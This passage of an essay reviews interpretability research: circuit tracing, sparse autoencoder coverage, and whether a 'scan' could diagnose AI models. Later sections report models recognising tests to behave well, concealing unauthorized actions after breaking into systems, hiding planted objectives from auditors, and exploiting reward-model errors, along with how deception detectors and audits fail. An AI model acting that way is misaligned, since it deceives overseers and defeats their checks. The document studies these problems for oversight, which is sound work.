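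Some researchers don't mind having several explanations, provided each one lets them predict and control the model. This is sensible for an engineer, but it fits poorly with the microscope metaphor, because a biologist who reports a structure under the microscope means that it exists, not just that assuming it exists is useful.

### Circuit tracing on open models

Other groups now trace circuits in open models. In August 2025, Lin announced in Neuronpedia's newsletter, *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*, that visitors could draw attribution graphs for Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese model, and run interventions on it. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied the method to a mechanism that researchers already understood. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the public software with an ordinary transcoder for each layer,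 which avoids the shortcut that a cross-layer feature can take.

This work shows that people outside Anthropic can produce readable graphs of models Anthropic didn't make. It can't show whether the graphs are right, because two groups using the same method can make the same errors.

Other researchers have measured how much a circuit changes when they repeat the search with different examples. Most of them study an older kind of circuit, a set of connections in the original model that supports a whole task. They compare two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 72, the score is 72/128, or 0.56. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a later paper by Méloux and others, reports an average score of 0.56 when the examples were redrawn at random from the same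 set. Circuits in larger models were less stable.

Newer methods give more consistent results. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method that finds more consistent circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. It also reports that different wordings of a task activate different circuits, which would explain some of the earlier disagreement. For models that classify images, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports stability scores above 0.95 across 40 repetitions, even for the least stable of 100 categories. A circuit must be stable to be trustworthy, but a stable circuit can still be wrong, because a method can produce the same error every time, as a scratched lens does.

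*CircuitSteer* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about interventions too. The method finds a circuit in Gemma 2 2B and uses its features to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it less sycophantic. When the researchers drew new examples, the resulting circuits had overlap scores of only 0.58 to 0.77, but the effect on behaviour hardly changed. The method averages the directions of all the features involved, so the circuit's particular connections matter little. A successful intervention of this kind is therefore evidence about the features as a group, but provides almost no evidence about the connections between them.

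### What biologists did about artefacts

Defenders of the metaphor can reply that microscopes misled people too. Early lenses surrounded objects with coloured fringes. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists with electron microscopes saw folded structures inside bacteria, named them mesosomes and proposed functions for them. Researchers later found that the structures were damage from the chemicals used to prepare the cells, and were absent from cells prepared by rapid freezing. Biologists kept using microscopes, but learned to prepare the same specimen in more than one way, to examine blank slides, and to test an instrument on objects they already knew.

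Researchers who study models can do all of this, in some respects more easily. Their equivalent of a blank slide is a random network with the same architecture as the real one. Biologists can't make a bacterium that has the right chemistry but has never evolved. For simple methods like probes, the test takes little compute. If the real model scores higher than all of 20 random versions, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, just below the usual 5% threshold.

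A blank-slide control for attribution graphs would take more work, because researchers would have to train a new transcoder on each random network. The people who label and group the features would also have to work without knowing which network each graph came from. Researchers could then count how often those people found a convincing story in a network that had learned nothing.

For a language model, the equivalent of preparing a specimen by a second method is breaking the model into parts in a second way. The work on unfaithful circuits includes preliminary evidence that single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models. Even when the two agree, they are not fully independent checks, because both are trained by the same method to use few active features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron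 Basis* (2026) offers a more independent check. Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits through the model's own neurons, with no trained copy, and find that a computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with an autoencoder's features. In Anthropic's earlier tests, neurons had been harder to interpret than transcoder features. A step that appeared in both neuron and transcoder circuits would be much harder to dismiss as an artefact.

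Researchers can also decide in advance what evidence would count against their interpretation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a 2026 study in which Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models plan their rhymes. They required that a feature predict the rhyming word before the model wrote it and that changing the feature affect the word. Lindsey and colleagues used a different control in their work on rhyme. They repeated an intervention at each token of a poem, and the rhyme changed only when they intervened at the line break, where the attribution graph showed the relevant features.

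*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from these demands because such work is meant to suggest hypotheses. The exemption can apply to the graphs by Lindsey and colleagues, who present them as hypotheses. It doesn't apply to the explainer Anthropic published the same day, in which the company tells the public how Claude does arithmetic and writes poems.

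## How much of a model has been mapped

A mechanism can be real and still account for very little of what a model does. The word "map" makes this easy to overlook because it suggests a territory of fixed size, with a known share already covered. Nobody knows how much there is to map in a language model. The laboratories have reported their progress in four different measures, which readers of an explainer can easily confuse.

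| Measure | Figure | Where | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features found | About 12 million in use | Middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | Unknown |
| Features found | 30 million | All layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 | Unknown |
| Variance of the activations explained | At least 65% | Middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | All the variance at that layer |
| Known concepts that have a feature | About 60% | Middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | The London boroughs |
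| Prompts on which a graph gave insight | About a quarter | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts the researchers tried |

These figures are fractions of different things, so multiplying or averaging them would not give the share of a model that researchers understand. No single figure gives that share either.

### Twelve million features out of an unknown total

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had room for 33,554,432 features. About 65% of them were *dead*, meaning that they were not active on any token in a sample of 10 million. The smaller dictionaries wasted less, with about 2% dead in the one with 1 million features and 35% in the one with 4 million. Making the dictionary 32 times larger therefore produced only about 11 times as many live features, roughly 12 million instead of 1 million. "34 million features" describes what the team built better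 than what it found. (The test also can't tell a useless feature from one for something so rare that it didn't occur in the sample.)

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features to compare with the 12 million. They wrote that they wouldn't know how to tell if they had found every feature, and they weren't sure this was even the right way to frame the problem. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, which would mean they had found 1% of the features or fewer.

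That guess covers the whole model, but the team had examined only one layer, halfway through, which it chose because it expected to find abstract concepts there. The text it used to train the dictionaries contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users. This omission may matter less than it seems, since the training data also had no images and many of the features responded to images anyway.

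The increase from 12 million features to the 30 million of 2025 gives almost no indication of how much closer anyone is to a complete map. The 30 million belong to a different model and are spread over all its layers. They also come from a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates what the layers compute instead of describing the model's state at one point.

### What 65% of the variance means

The variance measure at least has a known total. Researchers compare the autoencoder's errors with the amount by which activations vary in the first place:

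variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, x̄ is the average activation, and both sums run over a large sample of tokens. An autoencoder that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the squared distances from the average add up to 200 and the squared errors add up to 70, the score is 1 − 70/200, or 0.65. Templeton and colleagues reported scores of at least 0.65 for all three dictionaries.

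The features may capture less than two-thirds of what the model represents at that layer, because common concepts dominate the variance. Suppose a layer represents 101 concepts that occur independently and have directions at right angles to each other. One is present on half of all tokens, with a strength of 2. Each of the other hundred is present on one token in 10,000, with a strength of 10. A concept with strength s that is present with probability p adds s² × p × (1 − p) to the variance. The common concept adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. Each rare one adds 100 × 0.0001 × 0.9999, or about 0.01, so the hundred together add about 1. An autoencoder that found only the common concept would explain about half the variance but capture only 1 of the 101 concepts.

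A high score for explained variance doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on features they had invented, and the autoencoders explained about two-thirds of the variance while missing almost all of those features. The score is more useful as a warning of how much the features leave out. In the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the features left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and the researchers could not say what was in it.

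### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues also checked their dictionaries for features matching items on lists of things the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and tens of streets in many of them. For each concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase that named it, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude describe each feature from the texts that activated it. A person then judged whether the description singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman failed, while one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

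Even in the largest dictionary, only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature. The model could list them all, so the dictionary was incomplete. But a concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction if several broader features together identify it. The team gives the example of New York City, which could be identified by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State.

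The researchers then repeated the test on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in text like the training data. A dictionary with N live features was more likely than not to include a concept that occurred at least about once in N tokens. With 12 million live features, the threshold was about once in 12 million tokens. Including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably take about a billion live features.

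This rule helps explain why Anthropic called a full set of features "cost-prohibitive" in its May 2024 explainer. The computation needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, and Templeton and colleagues expected that more features would require proportionally more text. If both hold, the computation grows with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion, about 83 times as many, would then take nearly 7,000 times as much computation for a single layer. The team expected that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more computation than training the model had. It called this untenable and wrote that the field had to find far more efficient algorithms.

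The boroughs test covers only concepts that somebody thought to list, and a larger dictionary would not fix this limitation. Nobody would have listed the high-low frequency detectors that Olah and colleagues found in a vision model, so a score of 100% on boroughs, elements and vegetables would not show how many features of that kind remained to be found.

### A quarter of the prompts

The attribution graphs of 2025 required a different measure because they describe how a model computes an answer, not just which concepts it represents. Lindsey and colleagues reported "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on the researchers' own sense of satisfaction, which they described as difficult to quantify, and the prompts they tried may not resemble what people ask Claude. They also warned that even in the successful cases, their discoveries captured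 only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The effect of prompt choice on such a figure is clearer for the small test model that Ameisen and colleagues studied. The replacement model produced the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. But the team had kept only prompts on which the original was right and less than 80% confident, to filter out uninteresting cases. The replacement model would probably have matched more often on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

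None of the graphs, including the successful ones, shows why the model directs its attention where it does. Ameisen and colleagues gave their test model the name of an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to the answer, while "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model directs its attention, in which case the graph leaves out most of the word's effect.

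The graphs also take time to read. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that a trained reader could find the key mechanisms in under ten minutes when the method worked, and could usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. In its explainer, Anthropic estimated a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, and noted that modern models write chains of reasoning thousands of words long. At two hours for 50 words, 5,000 words would take 200 hours if the work grew in proportion to length. It would probably grow faster, because each additional word can interact with all the earlier ones.

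### Why there may be no single map

More computation and time would improve all these figures but would not necessarily produce one finished map, because the features researchers find depend on the size of the dictionary they choose.

Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. It became two features in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest, each for something more specific. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. It makes the number of features a poor measure of progress, since ten of those eleven may only add detail to what the smallest dictionary already covered. The two larger dictionaries also had new features, including a group for earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest one.

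Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to separate these cases. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a feature improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, it added missing information, and if it made them worse, it duplicated information already there. To avoid testing every combination, the team sorted features by how closely their directions matched, which predicted the effect fairly well. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary made considerably larger errors on texts where that feature was active.

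Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but large ones can have a different fault, which is to combine features that the network represents separately. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and would describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and would need only the "blue square" feature. Training rewards descriptions with few active features, so it favours the nine combinations, although the six simpler features are closer to how the network works.

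To see whether this happens in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It rebuilt each direction from about four parts, drawn from a list of 2,304. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The parts of the rugby feature included sports, Ireland and words that start with R. When the team gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to, it chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a dictionary of similar size that the team had trained directly on the original model.

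The parts in this decomposition explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so an "Einstein" feature may well contain something beyond science, fame and Germany. The team also studied only GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries smaller than Anthropic's. But the result fits what training would be expected to produce, and it leaves no obvious point at which to stop enlarging a dictionary, because a small one misses features and a large one merges features that a smaller one keeps separate. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether a model has a unique, complete list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

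The comparison with maps is a good defence of using several dictionaries, but it doesn't justify stating what percentage of a model has been mapped. Geographers also draw maps at many scales, and nobody calls a road atlas false because it leaves out footpaths. But maps of different scales agree on the area of the country, and dictionaries of different sizes provide no equivalent of area. The number of features is more like the length of a coastline, which keeps growing as the surveyor uses a shorter ruler.

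### Complete wiring diagrams of brains

Neuroscientists have finished wiring maps for some small animals, while interpretability researchers have nothing comparable for language models. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They traced the connections among the adult's 302 neurons from thin slices under an electron microscope. In October 2024 FlyWire, a large collaboration, published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections.

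Nearly four decades after the worm's diagram appeared, biologists still can't predict most of its behaviour from it. The diagram shows which neurons are connected, but it mostly leaves out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to. In 2023 researchers at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of the others. The signals often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, partly because of these chemicals.

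Results from the fly have been more encouraging. In 2024 another team built a simple simulation from the fly's wiring and estimates of which chemical each neuron uses. It predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed a good number of the predictions. The complete wiring diagram did not explain the behaviour by itself, but it helped researchers choose which neurons to study.

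Biologists had to map the worm's wiring, whereas the developers of a language model have its full wiring from the first day. By the standard of the worm's diagram, coverage is already 100%, yet the model remains mysterious. The developers lack a list of parts, which the worm's biologists could take for granted. Two laboratories counting the worm's neurons will both get 302, but the number of features they count in a model will depend on the sizes of their dictionaries.

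The comparison also suggests that researchers would still have much to do after listing every feature. Templeton and colleagues expected the sheer number of features and circuits to be a problem even if researchers solved all the others.

### Broader coverage and narrower aims

Gemma Scope 2 comes closest to systematic coverage of whole models, though more in breadth than in depth. According to Google DeepMind's technical paper, it includes autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They cover three places in each layer: the output of the attention layer, the output of the MLP layer, and the running total that the model passes on. The autoencoders that cover every layer have about 16,000 or 256,000 features. Those with a million features exist at only four layers per model, and all are far smaller than the 34-million-feature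 autoencoder that Anthropic used on one layer in 2024.

The release includes cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest models. According to the technical paper, they are hard to scale because their features can write to every later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. A model with twice as many layers needs a transcoder about four times as large, even with the same number of features per layer. For some configurations, the team also released several versions trained from different random starting points, which outsiders can use to check how much of a map comes from the model and how much from chance in a single training run.

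Other researchers have had the opposite problem of too many feature activations to look through. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, many of them "boring" ones for syntax or specific words. Researchers in the company's fellowship programme tried averaging activations over each conversational turn and training an autoencoder on the averages. If 100 features are active on each of 500 tokens, an ordinary autoencoder gives 50,000 activations to look through, while one trained on averages might give 100.

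The researchers compared the averaged autoencoder with an ordinary one on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Chinese model. In one conversation, the assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and it wrongly answered 95. The ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged one's top feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an investigator would want to know. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. The researchers called this test "coverage", yet another meaning of the word, and by this measure a far shorter list of features covered a conversation better. The averaged features were worse for picking out one turn from ten, with 74% correct against 95%, because they had lost the specific words.

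Some newer tools don't attempt an inventory. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced in *Circuits Updates* for October, reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers without first building a dictionary of features.

Both laboratories have stopped treating a complete account as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific problems in AI safety and measuring progress by results. Anthropic's team announced a similar change in the priorities update of 3 December 2026, where Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on pursuing full understanding.

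Most of his reasons concern urgency. Researchers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, which is becoming less informative as models reason more internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and Anthropic wants its interpretability researchers to help find out why.

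A complete map may still be possible, and a more efficient method could make it an attractive goal again. But these reasons change how much mapping counts as enough. Someone investigating why a model hid a forbidden action needs to find what caused that decision, but doesn't need features for the London boroughs that still lack them.

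## Whether a scan of a model could diagnose it

An incomplete map of a model could still be enough for a diagnosis, since radiologists find tumours without understanding the rest of the brain. In April 2025, Amodei forecast a "brain scan" of this kind, a check-up with a high probability of detecting deception, power-seeking, openings for jailbreaks and cognitive weaknesses. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. Anthropic also aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

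He was in a hurry because he thought AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses might exist as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. He considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them without understanding how they work at all. One reason he supported restricting chip exports to China was that a lead of a year or two could leave time to finish the scan. He also said that testers can't rely on watching how a model behaves, because a deceptive model would behave well in tests. Questioning it would be a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists.

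His worry about behavioural tests soon proved justified. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero. Nanda, Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind recount that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction linked to being tested from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. This work was useful, but it was far from a check-up, because the researchers knew what they were looking for.

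### Two objections to the forecast

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied within weeks in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare a model to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to use, about a paragraph, has to leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases in which safety problems often arise.

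They also list methods that disappointed. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that a classifier relies on, barely changed when researchers set layers of the classifier to random values. An analysis of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, took months, and its findings held up less well when the researchers slightly changed the format of the task.

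The argument about compression counts against explaining a whole model, but a diagnosis can be very short. A doctor who knows that a patient's arm is broken can set it without knowing much else about the patient. Rare cases are a bigger problem for Amodei, because a model that misbehaves only in unusual circumstances might look healthy on every text the testers try.

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study patterns across many neurons inside a model instead of individual mechanisms. They think the MRI comparison supports this approach, because an MRI scan can show which areas of a brain are associated with a task but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

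The other objection came from within the field. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda in 2025, Nanda no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. That December, Nanda, Smith and their colleagues proposed judging tools by *proxy tasks*, measurable stand-ins for the real goal, such as finding a hidden aim deliberately trained into a model. They regretted spending much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing how low an error would be useful. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but these mostly did not. They still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

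They claim that full understanding is one bet among several and that partial understanding is often enough, but not that full understanding is impossible. One reply to the post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. That is a fair defence of basic research but a poor defence of "MRI for AI", because anyone who promises a diagnostic test has already said what it is for, so it is fair to ask them how often it is right.

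### Anatomy and activity

"MRI" can refer to two kinds of scan. Structural MRI shows anatomy, so a radiologist may see a tumour whatever the patient is thinking about. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of which brain regions are active, usually while the person performs a task. Doctors use structural scans to diagnose many diseases. They use functional scans for some purposes, such as planning brain surgery, but not routinely to test for mental illness, let alone dishonesty.

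The tools in the laboratories' explainers are more like functional MRI than structural MRI. Autoencoders and attribution graphs describe activations, which exist only while a model is processing a text. Anthropic's information sheet for businesses was evidently referring to functional MRI, since it mentioned MRI together with EEG as a way to measure brain activity. But the doctor in Amodei's comparison finds a disease, prescribes a drug and scans again, which doctors mostly do with structural scans. His comparison therefore gives tools that resemble functional MRI the reputation of structural scans.

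A structural scan of a model would have to find the fault in the weights, so nobody would need to guess which text brings it out. A functional scan would record the model's activations during a task, which somebody must choose. If a model deceives people only when handling a company's accounts, its activations during a chemistry quiz may show no sign of this. The measurements are better than a neuroscientist's, though, because activations can be read exactly, while fMRI tracks brain activity through blood flow, which is slow and indirect.

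### What doctors know about a test

Before doctors trust a scan, they need to know what disease it is meant to find. They also need reference cases, patients whose condition they have established another way, such as by examining a tissue sample. They can then measure the scan's *sensitivity*, the proportion of ill people it flags, and its *specificity*, the proportion of healthy people it clears.

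A test can have high sensitivity and high specificity and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scan with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity examines 10,000 cases, of which 1% are bad.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. In general, if p is the proportion of bad cases,

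share of alarms that are right = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Catching all 100 bad cases would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17%, whereas a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 90%. The share also depends on how common the problem is. If half the cases were bad, about 95% of the original scan's alarms would be correct, so a developer who tests a scan on equal numbers of good and bad examples will overestimate how reliable its alarms are when bad cases are rare.

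No laboratory releases 10,000 models, so the cases are best thought of as conversations. For a single model, the 1% would be the investigators' estimate, before the scan, of the probability that something is wrong. An alarm would raise that estimate to 15%, which is too low for a diagnosis but ample reason to investigate further, as a doctor orders a biopsy after a worrying scan.

### No agreed cases of the disease

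For deception, the problem Amodei listed first, researchers don't yet have the reference cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before. Of these examples, only a poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. One could test the dog by seeing whether it gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog, so a detector that catches it may still miss strategic deception.

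Role-play causes another difficulty. One widely used set of tests casts the model as a Secret Service agent in one scenario, guarding classified documents and with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as though it were writing a story. Elsewhere, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival Chinese model. Gemini kept to this so firmly that the prompt may have changed what it believed, in which case its false statements about itself were not lies.

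Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that it is deceiving someone, which is enough to label the case as deception. But a collection of such cases leaves out every deception that the model doesn't write down, and people would need a scan to detect those.

Detectors exist, and their record shows why the choice of reference cases matters. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), simple probes for deception did almost perfectly on the kind of test their developers used, but did worse than guessing, on average, on other kinds of material after the models were trained further. The examples used to build the probes seem partly responsible. In the paper's experiments, probes built from both honest and deceptive examples could detect the truth from activations where probes built only from honest ones failed. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also reports failures when eight earlier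 probes were retested on models playing characters who contradict established facts.

### Models with planted faults

Researchers can make up for the shortage of reference cases by deliberately giving a model a fault and asking others to find it. In the first well-known exercise of this kind, in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams discovered it. Amodei was encouraged that some of them had made good use of interpretability tools. But success depended on access to the model's training data, much as a doctor's diagnosis might depend on a patient's medical records.

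In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported that an automated agent had found seven of ten planted behaviours. The agent held hundreds of conversations with each test model and did not use a scan.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared interviews and scans directly in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool didn't look inside the model under investigation. It used a second model to write many different openings for the first to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58%.

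Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised the agent's average success rate from about 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but made it perform slightly worse on the models trained hardest not to confess. They helped more in one case, where the agent found a planted hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 after an autoencoder turned up features related to regulation and criticism of government. With either of two tools that didn't look inside the model, it succeeded in 15 of 16. In other cases the readings were noisy and the agent followed false leads. When it pushed a model's activations towards honesty, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have.

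AuditBench can't measure specificity, the rate at which healthy models are correctly identified as healthy, because all 56 of its models have something wrong with them and it allows ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two healthy models among five, and a human auditor identified all five correctly, but did so from their behaviour. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, since brief training on a narrow subject tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations.

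### A scan that produces sentences

The tool that has come closest to Amodei's description is the *natural language autoencoder* of May 2026, in which one copy of a model puts an activation into words and another rebuilds the activation from the words alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the first copy the verbaliser and the second the reconstructor. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training makes the average of

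‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. This is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder again, with English sentences in place of a list of feature strengths.

The formula does not reward a text for being true or even readable. In early runs, the text sometimes turned to gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The team therefore asks Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and first trains both copies on the resulting summaries. The team admits that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage, and 60% to 80% after full training.

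The method has led to at least one diagnosis that researchers could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that, well before it answered, the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched for such data and found it.

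The new tool found a planted fault more often than other tools did, but it still usually failed. The team tested it on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive, which was to exploit known errors in the program that scores answers during training. This motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic reported that, without access to the training data, an automated auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of its investigations with the new tool, against less than 3% with other tools. The result also depended on which layer of the model the team used to train the tool. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the texts mentioned some of the odd habits but never the motive.

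It is also hard to be sure that the texts come from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had the same knowledge in its own weights and may have been recalling it. Similarly, a radiologist who has read a patient's file may report something from the file that isn't visible on the scan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

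### False readings

Some of the tool's claims are about the passage the model has been reading, so errors in them are easy to catch. For a passage on Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such false claims are common, and further training did not make them rarer. Broad claims were true more often than details, and repeated claims more often than isolated ones, which gives some support to the team's practice of looking for recurring themes. But a diagnosis depends on claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check against the passage.

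The most widely reported readings were of this kind and suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, although it never said so. In ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website, the figure was below 1%. As a further control, the team examined 50 transcripts of coding work inside the company, and the tool flagged two of them, or 4%. In both, people were discussing how to design tests for AI, so the tool had apparently picked up the subject of the conversation rather than a belief by the model that it was being tested. With so few transcripts, the true rate of such flags could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%.

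The results also depend on the counting rule. The team took readings at 50 points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any reading mentioned a test. If each reading independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a false alarm, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The rule can also miss cases. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the readings indicated suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did. The team therefore recommends using the figures only to compare situations. Those comparisons came out as expected, since rewriting test questions to sound more natural tended to lower the readings.

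Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a more basic objection. A successful round trip proves that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but the text may still describe it wrongly. Similarly, a hospital wristband identifies a patient without naming the illness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test of a closely related method in which the text was enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

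One experiment suggests that the tool's texts also reflect something that affects the model's answers. The team's instructions told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward. When then asked for an odd number, it nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. However, the setting is artificial, and the effect didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

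### Tests with known answers

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) supplies some of the missing reference cases, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, the model sees 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. If the model gets the last question wrong, the researchers remove the square and ask again. A changed answer means the square caused the mistake. They then check whether someone who sees only the tool's text could have worked this out.

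They also improved the tool by giving it activations from many layers and from earlier in the text, and by penalising false claims during a short final phase of training. The new version made considerably fewer false claims and did better on most of their tests, but not on the one with the square. More training didn't help either, and it lowered the scores on some other tests even while the reconstructions kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld's point that a good reconstruction and a useful description are different things.

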